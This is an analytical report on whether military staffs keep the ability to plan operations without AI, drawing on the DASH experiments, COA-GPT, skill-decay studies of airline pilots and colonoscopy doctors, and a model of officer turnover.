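# Keeping military staffs able to plan without AI

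## How military staffs plan, and what AI now does for them

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and write orders for a commander. Headquarters have staffs because no one person can keep track of the enemy, the terrain, the supplies and the condition of every friendly unit and still have time to make decisions. In the United States, AI systems now do part of this work by summarising reports, drafting documents and proposing plans. If AI comes to produce most of a headquarters' plans, the officers there will produce fewer themselves and may then be unable to plan if the AI fails, an enemy cuts the network or the commander stops trusting the output.

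A staff's fallback planning capacity is its ability to produce workable plans in time without the AI. No military has published a full test of this capacity, in which a human staff takes over a campaign that an AI had been planning. Much of the evidence therefore comes from aviation, medicine, airline scheduling and chess, and how far it applies to military planning depends on what staff officers do.

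### One planning cycle

In a hypothetical case, at six in the morning a division orders one of its brigades, a force of several thousand soldiers, to seize two bridges by dawn the next day. Each section of the brigade's staff (intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) already has a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. The logistics officer therefore knows that one battalion has fuel for only half a day.

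The staff first works out what the order demands and what limits apply, a step called mission analysis. The intelligence section studies the ground, the weather and what the enemy is likely to do. The officers then devise courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission, stated in outline. The brigade might attack both bridges at once, or feint at the northern one and cross at the southern, or send infantry over the river at night to take both from behind.

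Officers next compare the courses of action by playing each one against the enemy's likely responses, typically three moves deep (action, reaction, counteraction). They record the results in a table with time periods across the top and kinds of activity, such as manoeuvre or supply, down the side. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) described four or five officers at a brigade, ranked from captain to lieutenant colonel, spending two to eight hours on this detailed work, supported by a larger staff. The commander then chooses a course of action and refines it, and the staff turns it into a written order. The tasks in that order become the missions of the battalions below, whose own staffs run the same cycle on a smaller scale. At the highest headquarters, the cycle can take weeks or months.

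Once the fighting starts, the staff compares events with the plan and revises the plan when events differ too much from it or an opportunity appears. A takeover, in which the human staff takes over planning from the AI during an operation, would happen at this stage. Written guidance has neglected revision. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) noted that the US Army manual of the time explained in detail how to prepare a plan, but doubted that it covered monitoring and replanning as well. The Army has since replaced that manual, but the basic sequence survives. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) still divides planning into mission analysis, then the development, analysis and choice of courses of action.

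Real staffs often depart from the manual. A 1993 review of several hundred studies and reports, which the National Research Council drew on, found that staffs often skipped the wargame or ran it superficially, and often did not produce several distinct options. When they did produce three, officers sometimes called them the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". Some researchers think experienced people normally decide this way. They recognise a situation, take the first plan that seems workable and look for another only if it fails. If these researchers are right, a planner's skill depends heavily on remembered cases, which a planner accumulates by planning.

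### Judgment and production

Some steps of the cycle require judgment, and others are production work. An older Army teaching text called developing courses of action the "art" of command and analysing them the "science" of control. Rasch and colleagues observed that much of the labour went into computation, such as working out how much fuel a move will burn or how long a column needs to reach a river. They left inventing a course of action out of their experiment with planning software because they considered it highly creative. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence policy, likewise describes collecting data and assembling briefings as work that takes staff time but requires no judgment.

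In the bridge example, the fuel calculations, march tables, map overlays and formatting of the order are production. The staff needs judgment to decide what the division really needs from the operation, which enemy response to plan against and how much risk the night crossing is worth. Saying that the plan has stopped working also takes judgment.

The running estimate is hard to classify this way, because compiling it is largely production, but the officer who compiles it also learns the situation. A logistics officer who adds up the fuel reports by hand finds out which battalion is short and probably also which battalion's reports tend to be optimistic. If software does the adding, the total may be more accurate, but the officer may know less. This is an inference from how the work is organised, and nobody quoted so far has measured it, but it is a reason to doubt that an AI can take over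 production without affecting judgment.

### What AI does in the cycle in late 2026

AI can play three roles in military planning. In drafting, it writes up or summarises content that people provide. In proposing options, it generates courses of action and people choose among them. In AI-directed operations, it produces most of the plans and orders, and people either approve them or only set the aims.

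Using AI for drafting is already routine. The Pentagon gives its workforce access to commercial language models through a portal called GenAI.mil, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the two additions on 31 August. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that at an Army course in May 2026, the head of a nine-person team that writes corps and division orders was building a tool he calls "OPORD in a Box". It would automate operations orders (OPORDs) from a store of past ones.

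The course taught officers' instructors to build on the Maven Smart System, the platform through which AI reaches most American headquarters. Maven, developed by Palantir, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps on one display and helps users find targets and weigh responses. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or function, was using it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). That month the Pentagon moved to give Maven permanent funding, although it had just declared Anthropic, whose model Claude was one of Maven's components, a supply chain risk (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). An agreement of 1 October opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps. The Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports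 with a Maven application (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026), a change that bears directly on running estimates.

Using AI to propose options is newer, and there is less public evidence for it. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The announcement promises rigorous testing but reports no results. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents are also meant to recommend courses of action under human supervision.

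COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, is easier to examine because its developers published the method. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a general-purpose language model excerpts of Army doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of the units on both sides. The model returned several courses of action within seconds, and a person could correct the chosen one in ordinary sentences. They tested it in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river against an enemy that mostly held fixed positions. The human corrections were the same two standard instructions every time. Goecks and Waytowich reported that the system produced sound plans faster than a human expert or earlier learning algorithms, but conditions in such a game are very different from those in a brigade command post.

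In July 2026 the Army took a later version to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. In its account, published by the military media service DVIDS, the Army still calls the system experimental and gives no performance figures. The questions it leaves for future work include how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will then need.

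Fully AI-directed campaigns remain a prospect. The software vendor Scale AI is developing a planning system called Thunderforge. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written on the company's behalf, forecasts "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. Even in cyber operations, where the Army is assigning AI agents whole roles on a team, the responsible general said in October 2026 that a human still safeguards all of their work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude from this, and Park and colleagues say that few public evaluations exist of systems covering the whole planning process.

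### The DASH experiments

Most of the public numbers come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each experiment, software teams build tools for one step of battle management, the fast direction of aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight, and military crews try them in a simulation. Accounts of the results seem to contradict each other because they describe different experiments. In one, 97 per cent of an AI's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the humans' plans. In another, the AI produced plans that would not work.

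| Experiment | Task | Crews without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Judge which actions against an object are permissible, possible and desirable | Baseline run; no figure given | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent viable | Under a minute; 97 per cent viable for the best tool |

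In DASH-1, crews played a combat scenario with their existing tools to set a baseline, then played a similar one with the new software (Edwards, 2025, *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*). Because crews always used the software second, practice may account for part of the gain.

The unworkable plans came from DASH-2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quoted Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force as saying that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. An error like that looks reasonable on paper, so catching it requires someone who knows the weapon.

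The Air Force's own release on DASH-2, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The general and the release can both be right, since people also choose badly matched weapons, but the release gives no error rate for the crews. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reported that companies struggled to put data from different sources into a common form and that each solved the problem in its own way.

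Even the speedup reported for DASH-2 depends on how it is calculated. Breaking Defense divided time by the number of options, which gave one every 320 seconds for the crews and one every 0.8 seconds for the software, a factor of 400. The colonel in charge spoke of recommendations sixteen times as fast.

The figures of 97 and 48 per cent come from DASH-3, and Henley published them for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. They are not directly comparable, because the 97 per cent is the score of the best tool from seven teams, while the 48 per cent covers the human options generally. The release gives no score for the other tools.

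The crews and the software also had different preparation. Both received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages beforehand, the colonel told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The crews, mostly trained for air operations, had an hour for problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and the organisers deliberately kept them under stress. The simulation included weather, the source of the general's example in DASH-2, only when human controllers introduced it by hand, using cards. The colonel also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

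DASH-3 therefore shows that good software with clean data can beat tired people on unfamiliar problems. It does not show whether relying on AI erodes skill, because these crews had not been relying on it. The result is still worrying for anyone counting on humans as a fallback. A staff taking over an AI's campaign would also face unfamiliar material, little time and a lot of stress, and in roughly those conditions practising professionals produced viable options about half the time. The comparison is loose, since battle managers work in minutes and a campaign staff in days.

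Later experiments have not settled the quality question. In May 2026 the Air Force chained three AI tools together, and one captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. The analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Henley's release on the July 2026 experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no viability figures.

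### What a staff needs in order to plan without the AI

Fallback planning capacity has four parts: planning skill, knowledge of the current situation, people and tools, and time. The staff has to know where its own units and the enemy are now, and what the present plan was trying to achieve. It needs enough trained officers, but some advocates of AI want smaller staffs. It also needs working maps, communications and planning aids, which can disappear with little notice. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

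The other parts all affect how long a staff takes to produce orders, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a division headquarters loses its AI at noon, its brigades need new orders by midnight, and the staff takes six hours to make a plan. If the officers have kept their own running estimates, they might spend one hour checking them and finish at seven in the evening. If the current picture existed only in the AI, and they need eight hours to rebuild it by radio, they finish at two in the morning, which is too late even though they are just as skilled.

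The classic argument that automation weakens this capacity comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She described industrial plants where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills fade without use, and so does the ability to quickly recall how the plant behaves. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Automation therefore takes away the practice operators need for when it fails, and they need more skill than before because the system tends to fail when something unusual is happening.

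Soldiers worried about depending on computers long before language models. In 2002, Rasch and colleagues recorded a joke that a bullet hole leaves a paper map usable but turns a computer into a doorstop. Their experiment, with eight officers over three days, was too short to test for dependence. In 2026, War on the Rocks warned that officers who lose the habit of planning by themselves may be unable to do it when the network is down or the data are corrupt.

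Bainbridge's argument fits a headquarters imperfectly. When automation fails, a staff usually has hours to respond where a plant operator may have minutes, and it can share the work and write things down. But a campaign is far more complicated than a plant, and an enemy may have caused the failure. Bainbridge's operators also mostly watched the machine run, whereas officers who question an AI's courses of action, reject some and rewrite others still exercise part of their planning skill. Her argument doesn't establish whether that is enough to maintain the rest. Her practical conclusion applies to both settings: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

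## Skill loss in planners who stop planning

Bainbridge assumed that unused skills fade, which psychologists call skill decay. It matters which skills a headquarters loses first, because a staff that has only become slower is far better off than one that no longer notices a bad plan. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of skill decay in military planners.

### How an unused skill decays

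In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying and tested them four months later. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) held up surprisingly well if they had learned them well to begin with, but that their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. These cognitive skills included recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was wrong.

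American flying rules reflect the same difference. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but after six months they may no longer fly on instruments, which takes more thought.

Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills resemble tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas a cognitive skill "requires you to stop and think about the situation and your prior experiences". Feedback probably matters too. An aircraft responds at once to a movement of the controls, which prompts the pilot's next movement, but skipping a step in a procedure often has no immediate effect. Planning is mostly cognitive work with similarly delayed feedback. If the brigade staff in the earlier example forgets to ask how the enemy could reinforce the second bridge, it may not notice the omission until the enemy does so.

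In a 1998 meta-analysis of older experiments, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that, across many tasks, people lost more skill the longer they went without using it, and lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

The best protection against skill loss is thorough initial learning followed by use. Casner and colleagues also conclude from the 1971 experiment that hand-eye skills need good initial training and then occasional practice, while cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well someone learned them. In 1978 the US Army's research institute published a review of how people retain motor skills, and in the 1980s it developed a method that used features of a task, such as the number of steps and whether a written aid was available, to predict how quickly soldiers would forget it. The method suits tasks with a fixed sequence, such as putting a radio into operation,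 so it would cover the format of an operations order better than the choice between two river crossings.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables, waiting until he had forgotten much of them and relearning them in less time. He called the difference "savings". One explanation is that much of what seems forgotten is still in memory but hard to retrieve until the person practises again. An officer who once planned well should therefore recover much faster than a beginner could learn. This helps a headquarters that has a week's notice, but it helps much less if the AI fails at noon and the brigades need orders by midnight, because the officers would have to relearn while planning a real operation.

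### Airline pilots without their automation

Mengelkoch's pilots had stopped flying, but officers in an AI-directed headquarters would still work every day, supervising a machine that does what they used to do. Airline pilots have been in that position for decades. Casner and colleagues, at NASA and two Californian universities, tested 16 of them.

All 16 pilots were flying the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. The test took about five hours in a full simulator and used an airport where most of the pilots had never flown. A second pilot sat beside each of them and carried out tasks on request, but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

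The researchers first tested hand-flying. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed which way to steer, then by hand using only the basic instruments. Most flew accurately, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying on basic instruments alone at work. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases in each hand-flown condition and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worse during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and has to do many things quickly, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

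The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. Every pilot had trained thoroughly in this method and none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. The trouble came afterwards:

- Four pilots did not set the final approach course printed on their chart.
- Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more.
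- Three descended below the permitted minimum altitude.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a significant error. The pilots could still operate the equipment, so Casner and colleagues attribute the serious errors to weak higher-level skills: checking the chart, working out where the aircraft was and deciding what had to happen next.

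The last part of the experiment most resembles a staff's problem with a plausible but faulty plan. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong. But when the altimeter gave false readings, only 69 per cent checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 75 per cent followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half set it off no more than twice, while the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times before they resolved the problem.

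Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

About every two minutes during the flights, except during the failure events, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task in hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering statistically accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots. Mind-wandering was more strongly correlated, at 0.76, with the number of stall warnings in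 the airspeed failure.

Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their navigation skill if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and lose it if they let their attention drift. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. They tested each pilot once and had no earlier results to compare, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' thorough initial training, little recent practice and poor performance on the test. The more attentive pilots may also have always been better at navigating. The sample of 16 volunteers is also small for a correlation.

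With those reservations, the experiment is a better guide to staff work than most. Navigating is much like monitoring an operation. The pilot compares the present position with the plan, anticipates the next step and notices when position and plan no longer match. The pilots had the correct chart in front of them, but some did not consult it when they needed to. This weakens the argument that officers who forget something can always look it up in the manual, although the pilots had less time than a staff would have and no colleague free to remind them.

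### Planning a flight

Volz's Iowa State University thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation*, studied planning before a flight rather than navigation during it, although the plans were very simple. She first interviewed six pilots about how they plan flights. They named calculation (working out headings, times and fuel) and estimation (knowing roughly what the answer should be) as the skills most likely to fade. They relied on estimation to notice when a computer's figure looked wrong. They thought a pilot needed to learn the calculations by hand first, even if software would do them later, because the practice builds a sense of what answer is reasonable.

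Volz then taught students with no flying experience to plan a leg of a flight with a circular slide rule. She trained them until they got every practice question right, then tested them in five sessions, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept using it, another used an automated version, and a third alternated between the two. Forty-six students completed the experiment.

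All three groups got worse. The students who always worked by hand fell from 70 per cent correct to 50, those who alternated fell from 83 to 47, and those who used the automated version fell from 77 to 37. The automated group's loss was twice the manual group's, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Only the automated group found the final test more demanding than the first.

The manual group's scores fell between the first and second sessions, then stayed level. This suggests that the initial training was too short for the skill to stick, so some of the apparent decay in the other groups may be poor learning. The students also got no feedback on their answers, and no group stayed away for the full eight weeks. The experiment therefore shows that using the tool was a poor substitute for practice by hand, but not whether it was any better than doing nothing.

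A government-funded American study of more experienced people had a more encouraging result. Its final report, *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, has the same main title as Volz's thesis but is a separate work. The study compared three groups of eight airline-qualified pilots: those with recent flying experience, those who had been away for 6 to 12 months and those who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Collecting information, combining it and estimating appeared more prone to decay than predicting, planning and communicating. Even the pilots who had been away longest used the more vulnerable skills only slightly less often, and the report attributes part of the decline to factors other than time.

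If that ordering holds for a staff, officers would lose the habits behind the running estimate before they lost the ability to devise a course of action. They might still think of crossing at the southern bridge but no longer notice that the fuel reports contradict each other. But "planning" in the study meant managing an aircraft's flight path, a much narrower job than planning a brigade attack. The ranking is also tentative because each group had only eight people.

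The study also bears on how to divide work with an AI. A headquarters would most naturally hand over compiling and checking information, because this work is tedious and software does it quickly. But it may also be the work officers most need to practice regularly.

### The colonoscopy studies

More direct evidence comes from experienced doctors who used modern AI and then worked without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

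Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced such software into routine practice and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower.

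The main objection is that nobody assigned doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists three other possible explanations: a trend unrelated to AI, a change in the mix of patients and seasonal variation. The patient mix is a particular concern because AI was in routine use during the second period. If doctors tended to use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in examinations without it would fall even if nobody's skill had changed. The review found no other direct study of the question and treats the finding as an early signal.

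A Norwegian trial has since tested this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each of these three phases. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate but is easier to record.

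| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that there was no deskilling and no lasting learning.

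The trial makes a large general effect less likely, but does not rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of detection ranged from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12. The Polish estimate lies outside that range, but its own range is wide and overlaps with the trial's. The trial also used a different measure, a count of polyps of 5 millimetres or more, which would miss the change if the Polish doctors mainly stopped noticing very small adenomas. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining experience during the trial, which might have offset a loss, and three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

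Neither study tested another possible explanation. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and searched the screen as they always had. That practice would have preserved their skill. If so, skill loss depends on how much people rely on a tool, and merely having one available does little harm.

Both studies are further from military planning than the pilot experiments. Spotting a polyp is a visual task that a doctor performs alone, hundreds of times, in much the same form, whereas a good planner has to remember, calculate and imagine, and gets far less repetition. The Polish result therefore shows at most that a few months of routine AI use could be enough to affect experienced professionals. It is very weak evidence of how fast a staff would lose its planning skill, or whether it would at all.

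### What changes when the skill belongs to a staff

Collective planning can hide or magnify the loss of skill. An officer who has forgotten how to estimate a road march can ask someone who remembers, but the staff's plan also depends on every section being right. Suppose, with invented figures, that five sections each contribute one estimate, that each estimate is sound 95 per cent of the time, and that errors occur independently. All five will be sound about 77 per cent of the time. If skill loss lowers each section's reliability to 85 per cent, that figure falls to about 44 per cent. If colleagues catch and correct half of the errors, it recovers to about 68 per cent. A staff's resistance to skill loss therefore depends heavily on whether officers still check each other's work, which they may also stop doing when an AI combines the estimates for them.

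A staff can also lose skill without any of its members forgetting how to plan. Officers move to new posts every few years. If an AI plans most operations during one group's tour, those officers may still remember how to plan from earlier jobs, but they will not have learned to do it together, and they will have less to pass on to their successors. (The next section covers officers who never learned to plan.) The pilot and doctor studies tested individuals, so they did not measure this kind of loss.

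A staff has more time than a pilot, so some of the skill loss that causes mistakes in a cockpit might only cause delays in a headquarters, though those delays could still ruin the plan.

How the rarity of planning affects skill loss is harder to judge. Staffs plan major operations less often than doctors perform colonoscopies, and no two operations are alike. Their skill may therefore have been fragile before AI arrived, and each planning cycle an AI takes over removes a larger share of their practice. But people who always face new problems may rely more on general reasoning methods, which they also use in other work and which might last better than a memorised procedure. No study cited here distinguishes between these possibilities.

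Skill loss in planners would also be hard to detect. A hospital can count the adenomas its doctors find, but a headquarters has no equivalent measure of planning skill. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on false correlations. The article is about how far commanders can trust AI, but the same problem arises when judging officers. A staff could get worse at planning for years and blame the results on a difficult enemy.

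### What is known about military planners

The public evidence on military planners consists almost entirely of warnings. The most prominent is an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to CSET's notice, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), the essay examines how growing AI use could affect military decision-making and human judgment.

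In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense warns that generative AI could erode the critical thinking that national security work depends on. She cites research on office workers, writers and endoscopists, and calls the endoscopy study "niche". In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia also draw on research from other disciplines to warn military educators about people handing their thinking over to AI. The two warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because both rely on the same kind of civilian research and neither source includes measurements of officers' planning.

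The armed forces may not be collecting the missing data. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported in March 2026 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat suggested that the pace of deployment might be the reason. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, said in the same report that people who use AI more will use their brains differently, and that they must remain able to critique what it gives them.

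The DASH experiments do not fill the gap, since their crews had not been relying on AI beforehand.

### Does reviewing plans preserve the skill of making them?

Officers who question an AI's plans and reject some of them still get some practice. How much it helps depends on what they do.

In the earlier example of the attack on the two bridges, suppose an AI proposes a feint in the north and a crossing in the south. A hurried reviewer might read the plan, find it sensible and sign it. A more careful one might recalculate the fuel, check the crossing times and test the plan against likely enemy responses, and so practise much of the analysis that planners do. But neither would practise deciding from scratch what the operation should look like, because the AI has already done that. Seeing a reasonable answer also makes it harder to think of a different one.

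Casner's pilots are the best evidence on this, because reviewing a computer's work was part of their job. Standard procedures required them to supervise the flight management computer closely, for example by checking its descent calculation against a rough one of their own and a new course against the chart. After years of this, only one of the 16 could navigate without the computer and make no significant errors. An official duty to review is clearly not enough to preserve the skill. But the pilots whose thoughts stayed on the flight did better, as one would expect if active review preserves some skill. Both findings would make sense if many pilots had gradually reduced their checks to a formality.

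Just Security cites a study of office workers in which generative AI shifted their effort from gathering information and solving problems to verifying its output. The same study found that people who trusted the tools had more difficulty recognising when a task required critical thinking. Washington Technology describes Wharton research in which users relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Officers might well respond to AI in the same ways. Both studies concern civilian work, and officers whose decisions could kill people might be more careful, but they would also be more tired and have less time.

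An AI system that is nearly always right may damage its users' planning skill more than a mediocre one, even though it produces better plans while it works. In War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, an operator in the Nellis experiment, the third in the DASH series, describes the AI's output as an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Finishing such a plan gives officers practice, because they have to find what is missing and supply it. As the tools improve, officers will have less to finish.

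Review also depends on the skill it is supposed to preserve. Volz's pilots said they could spot a wrong figure because they knew from experience roughly what it should be. An officer with years of planning experience will likewise review an AI's plans well at first. If that experience fades, he will notice fewer errors, think the plans are better than they are, and see less reason to examine them closely. The headquarters would not notice this unless someone tested its officers without the AI.

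Review that takes effort probably slows the loss of planning skill, and routine approval probably does little to slow it, but this is an inference from pilots and civilians to military planners. In 2014, Casner and colleagues called for research on whether active monitoring preserves skill. They also doubted that people can be taught to monitor better, because it is so hard to stay focused on an automated system that seldom fails.

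## Officers who never learn to plan without AI

Unlike officers who have forgotten how to plan, those who have only ever planned with AI have no earlier skill to relearn. Augier and Porchia call this failure to develop a skill "never-skilling", a term from a medical paper. They also warn of mis-skilling, in which people pick up wrong habits from a tool.

How fast never-skilling spreads through a headquarters depends partly on how often its officers change posts.

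### How turnover removes the planners

*Military Personnel* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that about a third of American service members moved to a new station each year, and that the average time between moves was about two years. These figures are only roughly consistent, since a third a year would suggest three years between moves. They are also 25 years old, cover everyone in uniform and don't count officers who change jobs without changing bases. A third a year is still a reasonable round number for modeling staff turnover, though the actual rate may be higher.

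Suppose every officer on a staff can plan without AI. Each year a third of the staff leaves, and none of the replacements can plan without AI. Two-thirds of the original officers remain after one year, 44 per cent after two and about 30 per cent after three.

Suppose that a share *h* of the newcomers can plan unaided. If *c* is the share of the staff who can do so this year, next year's share is (2/3)*c* + (1/3)*h*. For a staff that starts fully competent, the share after *t* years is *h* + (1 − *h*)(2/3)^*t*. The second term shrinks towards zero, so the share tends towards *h*, and it does so whatever the starting share. The table shows this for three invented values of *h*.

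| Newcomers who can plan unaided | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 83% | 72% | 65% | 57% | 51% |
| 80% | 93% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 80% |

In the model, officers leave at random. With fixed three-year tours, the longest-serving would leave first, and none of the original planners would remain after three years. Newcomers in the model also learn nothing from their colleagues, which is too pessimistic for a staff that still plans together. But when an AI produces the plans, experienced officers have few chances to show newcomers how they would plan. Surgeons have had this problem too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites Beane's research on robotic surgery, which put the expert at a console in control of the procedure. Trainees became less necessary, and the approved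 ways of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found other ways to learn.

American tours are likely to get longer. The Department of Defense's *Permanent Change of Station Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes* describes a plan to halve the budget for discretionary moves by fiscal year 2030. Chipman (2026), in *Army reduces PCS moves to boost readiness and family stability*, reports that the Army is cutting more than 12,000 moves in fiscal 2026 and over 13,600 in 2027, partly to keep units together. If everyone on a staff could plan without AI and only a sixth of them left each year, about 58 per cent of the staff would still have that skill after three years, even if none of the newcomers did.

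Longer tours do not raise the level at which competence settles, and they could lower it. Suppose that each year a tenth of the competent officers who stay forget how to plan. Competence then settles at about 83 per cent of *h* if a third of the staff leaves each year, but at about 67 per cent if a sixth leaves, because more time has passed since the average officer's training. Longer tours help a staff that regularly plans together, but they mostly delay the problem in a staff that doesn't.

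No headquarters controls *h* by itself, because its newcomers learn to plan in schools and earlier posts. In the first years after AI arrives, *h* will stay high because most newcomers learned to plan before then. It will fall as officers who started their careers with AI reach staff posts. By then, a service may have concluded that AI does no harm.

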